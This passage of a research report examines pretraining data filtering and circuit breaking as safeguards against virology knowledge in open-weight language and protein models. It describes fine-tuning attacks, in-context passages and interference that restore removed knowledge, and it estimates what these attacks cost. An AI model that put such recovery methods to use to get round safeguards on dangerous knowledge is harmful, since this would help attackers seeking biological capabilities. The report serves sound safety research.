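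| Annealing text | More of DCLM, Flan (questions and instructions with answers), scientific papers, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange |
| Model design | Pythia 6.9B, from EleutherAI |
| Training code | GPT-NeoX, from EleutherAI |
| Labelled papers and test questions | WMDP, from the Center for AI Safety and its partners |
| Keywords and labels for the filter | Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta |
| Classifier | ModernBERT-Large, fine-tuned by the team |
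| Additional test material | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, and o3, from OpenAI |
| Processors for developing the filter | Donated by the cloud company CoreWeave |
| Processors for pretraining | 128 Nvidia H100s, under a contract worth $476,000 for all runs |
| Processors for attacking the finished models | Isambard, a British research cluster |

The team took only the design from Pythia. They did not retrain Pythia on a filtered version of the Pile or start from any of its 154 checkpoints. Using the original Pythia as the unfiltered model would have saved a training run, but it contains too little knowledge for the comparison.

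The team also used OLMo in ways that didn't make it part of the finished models. They copied the structure of OLMo 2's annealing data, which was possible because Ai2 had published the recipe. They also used OLMo 2 32B as one of three models to check WMDP-Bio for guessable questions.

Several of the parts are less open than the models they helped to produce. Researchers must register to download the labelled virology papers. Llama 3.3 is an open-weight model, and Claude and o3 are closed. Claude wrote 1,000 extra questions from the summaries of biology papers, and o3 picked out the WMDP-Bio questions that make no sense without their options. For jobs like these, the team needed only the models' output. But it needed access to the corpus and the training code, because it had to change the corpus and then train on the result.

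### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues take their main results from their two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio. The first contains the 868 multiple-choice questions left after they discarded the guessable ones. The second is a cloze test, in which the model does not see the answer options. It has 1,076 questions, because the team dropped 197 that need visible options, such as those with "all of the above".

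The table gives results for every filter setting the team carried through to the end of annealing. "Extra weak" uses the classifier with a much higher cut-off of 0.5, which removed only 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents and 2.02 per cent of annealing documents. MMLU is the broad knowledge test on which Pythia scores at about chance.

| Filter in pretraining / in annealing | Multiple choice | Share of above-chance score removed | Cloze | Share of above-chance score removed | MMLU |
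|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 42.97% | – | 36.34% | – | 44.92% |
| Extra weak / extra weak | 38.02% | 28% | 29.37% | 61% | 44.13% |
| Weak / weak | 35.25% | 43% | 25.74% | 93% | 43.91% |
| Weak / strong | 36.75% | 35% | 25.19% | 98% | 43.16% |
| Strong / weak (the paper's "weak filter") | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 84% | 44.82% |
| Strong / strong (the paper's "strong filter") | 35.37% | 42% | 24.44% | All | 43.21% |

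The columns on above-chance scores are calculated from the published results. A model that guesses gets about 25 per cent, so filtering can only be expected to remove the part of the score above that. For the weak filter on the multiple-choice test:

(42.97 − 33.99) ÷ (42.97 − 25) = 8.98 ÷ 17.97 ≈ 50 per cent

On the cloze test, the same model lost 9.57 of its 11.34-point advantage over guessing, or 84 per cent. The strong filter brought the cloze score slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

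In the blog post, O'Brien and colleagues write that their best filters reduced WMDP-Bio scores to "near-random chance". This fits the results on the cloze test, where someone guessing on all 1,076 questions would score between about 22.4 and 27.6 per cent nineteen times out of twenty. Both of the paper's main filtered models scored within that range. On the multiple-choice test, however, they scored 34 and 35 per cent, while the corresponding range for guessing ends at about 27.9 per cent. The filtered models therefore kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on that test.

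#### Why the two tests disagree

The filtered models may have learned some virology from documents the filter missed. They may also be using general biology to rule out wrong options, which works only when the options are shown. Some guessable questions probably remain, because O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three of their test models had guessed it.

The cloze test has the opposite weakness, because it is hard even for models that do well otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 72 per cent on the full multiple-choice test and 46 per cent on the cloze version. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze version. A model could keep some knowledge that is too weak to make the right answer the most probable of the four, and that knowledge would not show up in its cloze score. The multiple-choice result therefore probably understates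 what filtering removed, and the cloze result may overstate it.

The unfiltered model got 73 per cent of the 405 discarded questions right, the model with the weak filter 57 per cent, and the model with the strong filter 49 per cent. If models had answered these questions only by tricks such as choosing the longest option, a biology filter would be unlikely to lower the scores so much. Some of the questions were probably guessable because only one option is a true statement about biology, which a model that knows the subject can recognise without seeing the question. By dropping all 405, the team made the test harder to pass by such tricks but also lost some questions that measured knowledge.

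The filter removes some exam-style text, so the filtered models might also have scored lower because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after running the keyword search on these as well. Both models improved by about 2 points on the virology test, but the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the difference.

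#### How much of the difference could be chance

Small differences between the filtered models' scores mean little. The model trained with the strong filter scored higher on the multiple-choice questions than the one trained with the weak filter, which is odd because the strong filter removes more text, but the difference is 12 questions out of 868. The unfiltered model's reported score also varies within the paper, from 42.97 to 43.55 per cent, a difference of about five questions.

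The difference between filtered and unfiltered models is much more secure. Leaving aside the extra-weak filter, all four filtered models score at least 6 points below the unfiltered one on multiple choice and at least 9 points below it on cloze. The extra-weak filter removed less than 1 per cent of pretraining documents but eliminated 61 per cent of the above-chance cloze score, so much of the knowledge this test measures must come from a very small part of the corpus.

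General knowledge changed far less. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 points with the weak filter and 1.7 points with the strong one. The paper reports no observed damage to unrelated abilities, which seems fair for the weak filter. But both models that had the strong filter in annealing lost about 1.7 points, which suggests a small but real decline. Part of the decline may be in biology, since 4 of MMLU's 57 topics are on biology or medicine close to the filtered subject.

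The average score on the four general tests rose from 56.05 to 57.88 per cent with the weak filter, but this does not show that filtering improves a model. Nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also varied widely for reasons unrelated to filtering. The unfiltered model's score, for example, fell from 63 to 47 per cent during annealing.

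#### What each stage of training contributed

According to the scores on EleutherAI's model card, the unfiltered model was already ahead of the strongly filtered one at the end of pretraining, before annealing, by 10.4 points on the cloze test and 5 points on multiple choice. Annealing then raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score by 4.7 points but its cloze score by only 0.3.

This is surprising, because nearly a quarter of the annealing text came from scientific papers. One possible explanation is that annealing mostly taught the model to handle multiple-choice questions. About a sixth of the annealing text came from Flan, which contains many of them. On the cloze test, where this skill doesn't help, almost all of the difference came from filtering the ordinary web text used in pretraining.

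That does not mean developers can leave annealing data unfiltered. A direct test would require annealing a model with filtered pretraining on unfiltered text, and the published set includes no such model. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since the starting checkpoint is public and annealing uses only a tenth as many tokens as pretraining.

### The released models

The team published 18 models, all with 6.9 billion parameters:

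- Six completed both stages of training without any further safeguard. They are the unfiltered model and the five filtered ones in the table above.
- Four stopped at the end of pretraining. One is unfiltered, and the others had the strong, weak or extra-weak filter.
- Six received an additional safeguard called circuit breaking after training, three of them in an extended version.
- Two had the strong filter and also trained on false biology documents that Claude had written, to test whether wrong information would make a model still less useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

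Most of the models without circuit breaking come with checkpoints, so a researcher can compare a filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart at the same point in training and see when their knowledge begins to differ. The circuit-breaking models have only final weights, because the team applied the method to finished models. All the models work only in English. They had no instruction training, so researchers have to study them mainly with structured tests like WMDP-Bio. The team withheld the documents that the filters removed.

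Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes text on a chosen subject. The released set includes both versions of circuit breaking for the unfiltered model and for the models with the weak and strong filters. Researchers can therefore measure how much filtering and circuit breaking each add to the other in models that otherwise had the same training.

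The basic version of circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 43 to 29 per cent, below the score with either filter. On that test alone, circuit breaking would seem a better safeguard than filtering, even though the unfiltered model had trained on all the virology in the corpus. However, the model's cloze score fell only to 29 per cent, higher than with either filter. Combining circuit breaking with the strong filter lowered the multiple-choice score to exactly 25 per cent, but MMLU also fell by more than 5 points.

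## Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge: how durable filtering is

A model can score badly on WMDP-Bio because it never learned the material, or because a safeguard added after training stops it from using what it learned. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these two cases, which is why circuit breaking could look better than filtering on the multiple-choice test.

Researchers therefore measure how much more training it takes to restore the ability. A model that has to learn a subject from nothing should improve slowly, and only if the new text covers the subject. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little training may be enough, because it only has to undo whatever was blocking the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as putting a thin "wrapper" around abilities that mostly survive.

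The same measurement is useful in practice because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the protection a safeguard gives depends on how hard it is to undo. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering is tamper-resistant, meaning that a filtered model still scores below the unfiltered one after a given amount of further training. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good text, but they hope it will hold up against people who have little suitable data.

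### Further training on the removed subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models twice through the 24,453 papers in the WMDP collection, which took up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They averaged the results of four such runs. The test favoured the attacker because the WMDP questions draw on the same body of papers.

The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to its original score after a small amount of this training. The filtered models improved too, but O'Brien and colleagues write in the blog post that they were "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end. The paper claims that filtering is more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards because other researchers had undone those within several hundred steps or fewer. The attack was also longer than any in the ten earlier studies that the team compared, where the longest run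 was 3,000 steps.

The team stopped at 10,000 steps, before the filtered models had caught up, so we don't know how much training would be enough. A better attack might also get further with the same amount of text, so the result doesn't guarantee that the filtered models are safe against 10,000 steps of training. The team acknowledges both points and adds that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can manage a hundred steps of training can probably manage several thousand. The whole attack used less than 0.1 per cent of the 550 billion tokens on which the models were originally trained.

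### Further training on harmless text

The clearest evidence that circuit breaking hides knowledge comes from a test in which O'Brien and colleagues repeated the further training with ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. The circuit-broken models soon began to answer the virology questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models so much specialist virology, so the knowledge must have been in their weights all along.

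Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and this could accidentally remove a safeguard that relies on circuit breaking. An attacker could deliberately remove it the same way, without obtaining any documents about biology.

Circuit breaking did better in some other tests, as the table shows. Its extended version, which also trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances to its internal activity, had results broadly similar to the basic version's.

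| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on biology papers | Score rises but stays below the unfiltered model's | Protection soon disappears |
| Further training on harmless text | No change | Protection soon disappears |
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Some protection | Better protection |
| Direct interference with the model's internal activity | Better on cloze questions | Extended version better on multiple choice |
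| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Further training, then such a passage | Fails | Fails |

The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except the interference test, and there the exception was limited to multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the interference taught the models general tricks for choosing between visible options. That would fit the same interference's failure on cloze questions, which have no options to compare.

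Because the two safeguards fail in different tests, the team also combined them. Models with both resisted example questions and direct interference better than models with filtering alone. But the combination improved resistance to further training at most slightly, as expected if that training removes the circuit breaking and leaves only the filtering.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filter removes text from the training data, but a user can still paste similar text into the prompt, and a search tool can add it automatically. O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect using the 1,000 questions that Claude had written from the summaries of biology papers. The models answered each question once without the summary and once with it.

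The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small difference remained because the best answers draw on both the passage and background knowledge. Filtering had removed facts about virology, but not the ability to read a virology paper and use the information in it.

The circuit-broken models mostly failed these questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. But when the team first trained the models further on biology papers and then supplied the summaries, no safeguard held, not even filtering combined with circuit breaking.

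The paper offers a partial defence in a footnote. Someone who can give a model a search tool that finds dangerous information could use the tool themselves, so the model may not add much. This is reasonable for a question whose answer appears in the passage, but less convincing for a task that involves combining many papers, because a person might find all of them and still not know how to use them.

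For closed models, the weakness could even be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could serve one filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This depends on the company controlling what the model can look up, which it can't do once the weights are public.

### The cost of undoing a filter in protein models

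The *Deep Ignorance* runs did not establish how much training would restore everything the filter took away. Maiwald and colleagues measured this for protein models. They trained filtered models of all five sizes on 434,907 viral proteins that the filter had removed, for up to 5,000 steps (about 1.3 billion tokens). They counted a model as recovered when its average score reached that of the unfiltered model of the same size.

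Models of every size recovered. The table gives the computing required, in exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations), for the models with the broadest filter. The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. The costs use the team's assumptions about efficiency and a price of $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor.

| Parameters | Predicting missing parts of viral proteins | Predicting the effects of mutations | Cost of the more expensive recovery |
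|---|---|---|---|
| 8M and 35M | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 | Under $1 |
| 150M | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 | About $1 |
| 650M | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 | About $15 |
| 3B | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 | $47–79 |

Pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOP by the 6PD formula, so undoing the filter took at most about 0.4 per cent as much compute.

Performance on some groups of viruses took less compute to recover than on others. For the 650-million-parameter models, the figures in the table cover viruses that infect bacteria and viruses the team could not classify, which were grouped together. Performance on proteins from pathogens on government control lists took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOP to recover. Performance on influenza proteins had recovered by the first test, at no more than 0.6 exaFLOP, but filtering had barely affected it to begin with. The result for the listed pathogens is discouraging because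 these are the viruses that a safeguard would most need to cover.

The models recovered on average, but not on every dataset. After 5,000 steps, each model was still clearly below its unfiltered counterpart on at most two of 45 laboratory datasets, and the largest shortfall in correlation was 0.136. The models also became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins. Neither problem would much hinder someone interested in viruses.

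Maiwald and colleagues then checked whether a recovered model behaves like one trained on unfiltered data. They trained both further on the same laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. On viral proteins that neither had trained on in this stage, their average correlations were within 0.001 of each other. The filtered model's average was 0.063 lower when it received the same training without first being recovered.

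#### Training on related but permitted data

In protein models, further training on harmless data partly undid the effect of filtering. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before any such training. On a separate set of viral measurements, chosen to have no close relatives in the training data, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap.

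This seems to conflict with the Wikipedia result in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests used very different training data. The Wikipedia articles had little to do with virology, while the protein measurements were examples of the same task the team later tested, using other proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead by 0.091. The filtered model probably became better at judging mutations in general, without gaining the unfiltered model's knowledge of viruses.

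A similar test for language models would train a filtered model on papers about permitted biology instead of encyclopedia articles. If the model's virology score rose, an attacker could make some progress without any restricted documents. The Wikipedia test does not rule this out.

Knowledge of one group of viruses did not transfer easily to others, however. When the team removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model became worse mainly at those families. The broadest filter removed about 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but its effect on viral proteins as a whole was only about 1.6 times as large. A narrow filter may therefore achieve much of the effect of a broad one, at least in models that can't infer one family's proteins from another's.

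### Would *Deep Ignorance* cost less than $100 to reverse?

Maiwald and colleagues also state that recovering the performance lost to the filter in *Deep Ignorance* takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and would cost less than $100. The dollar figure is a sound estimate of what the attack cost, but the original results don't support the claim of full recovery.

O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors for their attacks. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four runs, which makes one full run close to 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The 6PD formula supports this reading:

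6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is again about 10 processor-hours at the efficiency the protein team assumes for its own runs. Even if each run had taken the full 17 hours on both processors, the cost would have been about $170.

But after those 10,000 steps, the filtered models were still below the unfiltered one. Regaining part of the lost knowledge costs fifty dollars, and nobody has measured the cost of regaining all of it. A run two or three times as long would still be cheap, but it might not help much, because the attack had already gone through the entire collection twice and further repetition would add no new facts.

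This also helps explain why the protein models recovered fully and the language models did not. The protein team trained its models on the viral proteins that its filter had removed. *Deep Ignorance*'s strong filter removed about 34.5 million documents from pretraining alone, many of them harmless, and the attack supplied fewer than 25,000 papers. As a share of pretraining tokens, the protein models' further training was also more than seven times as large as the language models'.

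#### The cost of suitable data

For language models, an attacker's main expense may be finding the right text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP benchmark and its collections cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help to assemble something similar. Truly dangerous text could be harder to collect than this relatively harmless substitute.

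The argument is plausible, but the $200,000 is a poor guide to the cost. That sum also paid for writing and checking test questions, which an attacker would not need. But the WMDP collection already exists, so the experiment measured what an attacker could do after someone else had done the sorting. The team withheld the documents its own filter had caught, and those documents would have saved an attacker some of that work. O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody really understands how the effort of collecting such data relates to how well training on it works.

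Protein data are different because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding them out of their estimate, and their figure of under $80 is close to the full cost for someone who knows how to train a model. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. In line with this conclusion, they did not release their models or fine-tuning code.

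### Does filtering work better in larger models?

The *Deep Ignorance* models all have 6.9 billion parameters, so they can't show how the effect of filtering changes with model size. In the protein models, the effect grew with size. Removing viral proteins from the training data increased the error in predicting missing parts of those proteins by 0.006 nats (a standard unit of prediction error) at 8 million parameters and by 0.173 nats at 3 billion. From 150 million parameters upwards, the filtered models were also worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds, and the gap was largest in the largest model.

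Two studies from 2026 found the same trend in language models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some, they removed entire medical documents from the training text, and for others only the medical tokens within documents.

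Researchers filter individual tokens because models can learn from fragments of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training pages. A document filter has to either discard the whole page or let the phrase through. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less harm to their ability in biology.

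To compare sizes, Rathi and Radford asked how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical error

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The token-filtering figure is probably less precise, because the unfiltered models did not cover a 7,000-fold range of compute. The estimate must therefore extend their trend to models smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained.

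Other tests still show a large effect. The biggest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Claude graded the models' written answers to common health questions and rated the token-filtered model's answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering, the approach used in *Deep Ignorance*, had a weaker effect on the written answers.

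Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range of model sizes to 5 billion parameters. They also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. They mainly studied an alternative to filtering, in which a single model is trained with a detachable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. A developer can switch a module off to get something close to a filtered model. For five combinations of subjects, the single model took a fifth of the training that separate filtered models would have needed.

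These results ease the worry, raised by the experiments with Pythia and OLMo, that larger models would learn more from the documents a filter misses. So far, unfiltered models have gained even more from size than filtered ones, so the gap between them has widened. But the filtered models in the protein study also became better at judging viral mutations as they grew, though more slowly. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of ability therefore has to check its actual score as well as the gap. The largest models in these comparisons are also far smaller than today's leading commercial ones.

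#### Is the effect also harder to undo?

It is less clear whether filtering becomes harder to reverse as models grow. Rathi and Radford report that their filtering withstood further training ten times better than a leading unlearning method. Roland and colleagues also found that filtering and their detachable modules resisted further training better than unlearning did, but that training used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe this as a test against an attacker with limited means and expect a larger effort to restore part of the ability.

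Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more tokens to recover from filtering. They had expected the opposite, since larger models usually learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster with each step, but filtering had also left them further behind. All the models had the same amount of pretraining, so the tokens needed for recovery also rose with model size as a share of pretraining. The team points out that this contradicts what Rathi and Radford found in language models.

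The results may differ partly because the two teams chose the length of training differently. Rathi and Radford followed a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget, under which a model with thirty times as many parameters trains on roughly thirty times as many tokens. If the text needed for recovery grew only tenfold, it would still fall as a share of pretraining. Both results could then be right, although proteins and English text may also behave differently.

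An attacker has to pay for the absolute amount of computing. If a model a hundred times the size of the largest protein model needed the same number of tokens to recover, the computing would cost about $8,000. It would cost more if the number kept rising. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That might be true for an individual, but $8,000 would not stop a well-funded group.

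### Why filtering toxic text gave mixed results

Filtering has worked less well when the aim was to change how a model behaves. Maini and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on text with toxic and otherwise harmful material removed, then gave them safety training. Li and colleagues (2025) separately ran similar experiments. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that some kinds of prompt could draw harmful answers from the filtered models more easily than from unfiltered ones. Both suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful material to recognise it and avoid producing it.

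If that were true in general, filtering out virology should also make a model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one filtered and one not. They used 250 harmful requests and had GPT-4o grade the answers. After further training on examples of compliance, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When the prompt contained such examples, the filtered model was considerably more vulnerable than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly in the virology tests, worked well on these models.

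One proposed explanation is that knowledge and tendencies depend on training data in different ways. A specific scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that has not trained on them is unlikely to state it correctly. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with any request, doesn't depend on any particular fact. A model can compose an insult from ordinary words even if every insult was removed from its training text.

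This explanation fits the results, but the direct evidence for it comes from one pair of small models, and the team warns against assuming that larger models would behave the same way. Rathi and Radford provide some independent support. They taught their models to refuse medical questions, and the models with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered model did. The filtered models could evidently recognise medical questions despite lacking medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford did not remove toxic text, however, so their result concerns only the part of the explanation about knowledge.

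Many abilities also fall between the two categories. Planning an experiment, for example, takes both facts and general reasoning skill. When O'Brien announced the paper in 2025, one reader objected that a capable enough model might infer the removed facts from the chemistry and biology it still had, and that only a general loss of ability could prevent this. WMDP-Bio can't show whether the objection is right, because most of its questions test established facts. The protein models showed little sign of inferring one viral family from others, but they are small and do not reason in words. The objection is stronger for the most capable current models than for a 6.9-billion-parameter model without instruction training.

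### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that the paper had probably made filtering look better than it was. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, although an attacker can train such a model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. The paper had reported both weaknesses, but he thought he should have presented the work mainly as evidence that filtering is not enough, instead of as a demonstration of what it can do.

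He also withdrew the argument in the footnote about search tools. In the summer of 2025, he had thought of language models mainly as chatbots, which could tell people little that they couldn't look up. A year later he had Claude agents running his experiments day and night, and they helped him enormously even though he could write the code himself. By the same reasoning, a model might greatly help someone who already has all the relevant papers. The comparison undermines his earlier argument, although it is imperfect because an agent can carry out a programming experiment from start to finish but can't do most laboratory work.

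O'Brien now thinks that a robust safeguard would have to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material later and from reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. Nobody yet knows how to build one, and he doubts that scaling up existing methods would be enough. He expects aggressive filtering to help for a while, then fail as models improve.

One reader replied by asking O'Brien which companies he meant, having seen little about filtering from developers of open models. Another argued that companies which advertise filtering tend to release weak models anyway, so it matters little whether the filtering works. O'Brien cited Moonshot, a Chinese developer that had said it filtered the data for a powerful new model. The second reader responded that the version with public weights would probably be much weaker than the one Moonshot was demonstrating. A third reader had become more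 hopeful about filtering. None of them disputed that further training or a well-chosen passage can get around a filter.

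## Is full openness really a prerequisite?

Outsiders have no good way to settle the argument about Moonshot's filtered model, because they would have to compare it with an unfiltered version that they don't have. The case for fully open models starts from this sort of problem and has four premises:

1. Researchers can measure the effect of filtering only by training matched models.
2. To train matched models, they need control of the data, code and recipe.
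3. Researchers outside AI companies have this control only if someone publishes those materials.
4. Results count as public evidence only if other people can check them.

Researchers can run filtering experiments without a fully open release. Companies run them privately, and an outside group can combine a corpus from one project with code from another, even if neither project has released a fully open model. Openness matters more for checking the results, though some checks don't require all of the training data, code and checkpoints.

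### Substitutes for training from scratch

Training two models from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to start from a finished one. The cheapest is unlearning, which anyone can try on an open-weight model with some text on the subject. It shows how a model behaves when it can't easily use part of its knowledge. But a little further training often restores that knowledge, so an unlearned model is a poor substitute for a filtered one in a study of durability.

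Continued pretraining works in the opposite direction, by adding text. A researcher could give one copy of a finished model extra virology papers and another copy the same amount of text on other subjects, then compare them. This measures what the extra papers add to a model that has probably already learned some virology, not what the model would have lost if its original training text had contained none. The two effects could differ a lot, since the tenth paper on a virus probably teaches a model less than the first.

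The method is more informative if the starting model is filtered. O'Brien and colleagues published their models from the end of pretraining, so other researchers can anneal the filtered ones on text with and without virology. If every token takes the same processor time, annealing takes about 1,400 of the 15,632 processor-hours in a complete run. At $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their protein models, annealing costs about $5,700 per model, compared with $62,500 for a complete run. Researchers can save this money only if someone else has already paid for the filtered pretraining and published the resulting model.

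Distillation is closer to training from scratch. A "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives every possible next token, instead of learning only from the actual next token. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) used teachers that had already been through unlearning and gave the students random starting weights. The students don't inherit the teacher's weights, so knowledge still hidden in those weights can reach them only through the teacher's predictions.

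O'Brien and colleagues describe the work of Lee and colleagues as distillation on filtered data and report that it durably suppressed knowledge in students of up to 500 million parameters, against up to 500 steps of further training. The description is slightly misleading because the knowledge was removed from the teacher rather than from the training data. According to the settings that Lee and colleagues list, the students trained on the same text as the original models, which was Korean and English in one experiment and arithmetic and English in another.

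In those settings, each student also went through as many training steps as its pretrained counterpart, so distillation didn't avoid the compute needed for pretraining. Distillation also requires a corpus. Someone with an open-weight model but not its training data could use a different corpus, but the student would then differ from the original model in more than the missing subject. Lee and colleagues judged their students against a model trained on filtered data, which they call the "gold standard", so they needed matched pretraining to know how close distillation came to it.

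Another way to save money is to run the real experiment on small models, as Rathi and Radford did from 61 million parameters upwards. This gives a proper comparison, but the effect of filtering grows with model size, so a pair of small models can show the direction of the effect, though not its size in a large model.

The premise about matched models therefore holds for measuring how much a model loses when certain documents are missing from its training text. The cheaper methods measure related things, such as how well a model's knowledge can be suppressed or how quickly it learns something new.

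### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Gradient routing leaves the sensitive text in the corpus but controls which weights learn from it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of every layer for the subject they wanted to remove, and the training program then treated each piece of text according to its label:

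- If the text was clearly on the subject, the program calculated corrections for all the weights but applied them only to the reserved ones.
- If the text was clearly on something else, the program switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- If the label was missing or uncertain, training went on as usual and any weight could change.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, and most of what the model had learned about the subject went with them.

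The method is meant to deal with documents that a filter misses. In ordinary training, a missed document can change any weight in the model. With masking, it mostly changes the reserved weights, which by then already do most of the predicting of text on the subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove its Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Even a few unlabelled stories quickly improved the model's Spanish when they used filtering. It improved more slowly with masking as the number of unlabelled stories rose, but the model's English was somewhat worse than with filtering.

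They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared masking with two filters, one that took out only the biology articles and a stricter one that also took out medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It needed about 6 per cent more compute to reach the same general ability.

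Masking was about as hard to undo as filtering. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match an ordinary model. The models trained with the narrow and strict filters needed 85 million and 92 million respectively, while a model treated with a leading unlearning method needed only 13 million.

Researchers can use masking instead of filtering, but they still have to control the training, because they can't apply masking to a finished model. Masking also takes more work than filtering, since they have to change the training code and the model's design as well as label the text. The experiment can be small, though. By the 6PD formula, training the model on 1.2 billion tokens of stories took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less than training a *Deep Ignorance* model. Shilov and colleagues also published their code, and Wikipedia is public, so a university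 group could repeat the biology test without any company's corpus.

The detachable modules that Roland and colleagues tested work on the same principle. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a model with modules for four subjects, so that one training run yields 16 versions. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models and is not sure it will. The tests measured how well the models predict text rather than their performance on real tasks.

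### What an outside group needs

Control of the training means being able to change the training text and train a model on the changed version. O'Brien and colleagues had this control and didn't start from anyone's finished model, so they could have run the same experiment even if nobody had released Pythia's weights, as long as Pythia's design and the training code were public.

The table separates what the experiment itself requires from what outsiders need to run or check it.

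| Component | To run the experiment | For outsiders to run it | For outsiders to check someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | A corpus that the researchers can change | Any suitable public corpus | The same corpus, if they want to retrain |
| Code and settings | Needed | Public code from any project | The same code and settings, if they want to retrain |
| Finished weights | Not needed | Not needed | Both matched models, if they want to test without retraining |
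| Checkpoints | Not needed | Not needed, but can save most of the cost | Useful for seeing when the models diverge |
| Labelled examples for the filter | Needed in some form | A collection they can obtain or create | The same examples or the finished filter |
| Processors | Needed | Needed | Many for retraining, few for testing |

These experiments strictly require only open components, not a fully open model. However, a fully open model supplies nearly everything in the table at once, along with evidence that the parts work together.

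An outside group could also collect its own web text and write its own training code, or work with a company that has both. AE Studio, a private firm, did its research on removable modules in collaboration with Anthropic. In such a collaboration, the company can decide which experiments go ahead and what the public learns about them. Only published data, code and checkpoints let outside groups run these experiments without a company's permission or the money to build everything again.

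### Filtering inside companies

#### Anthropic

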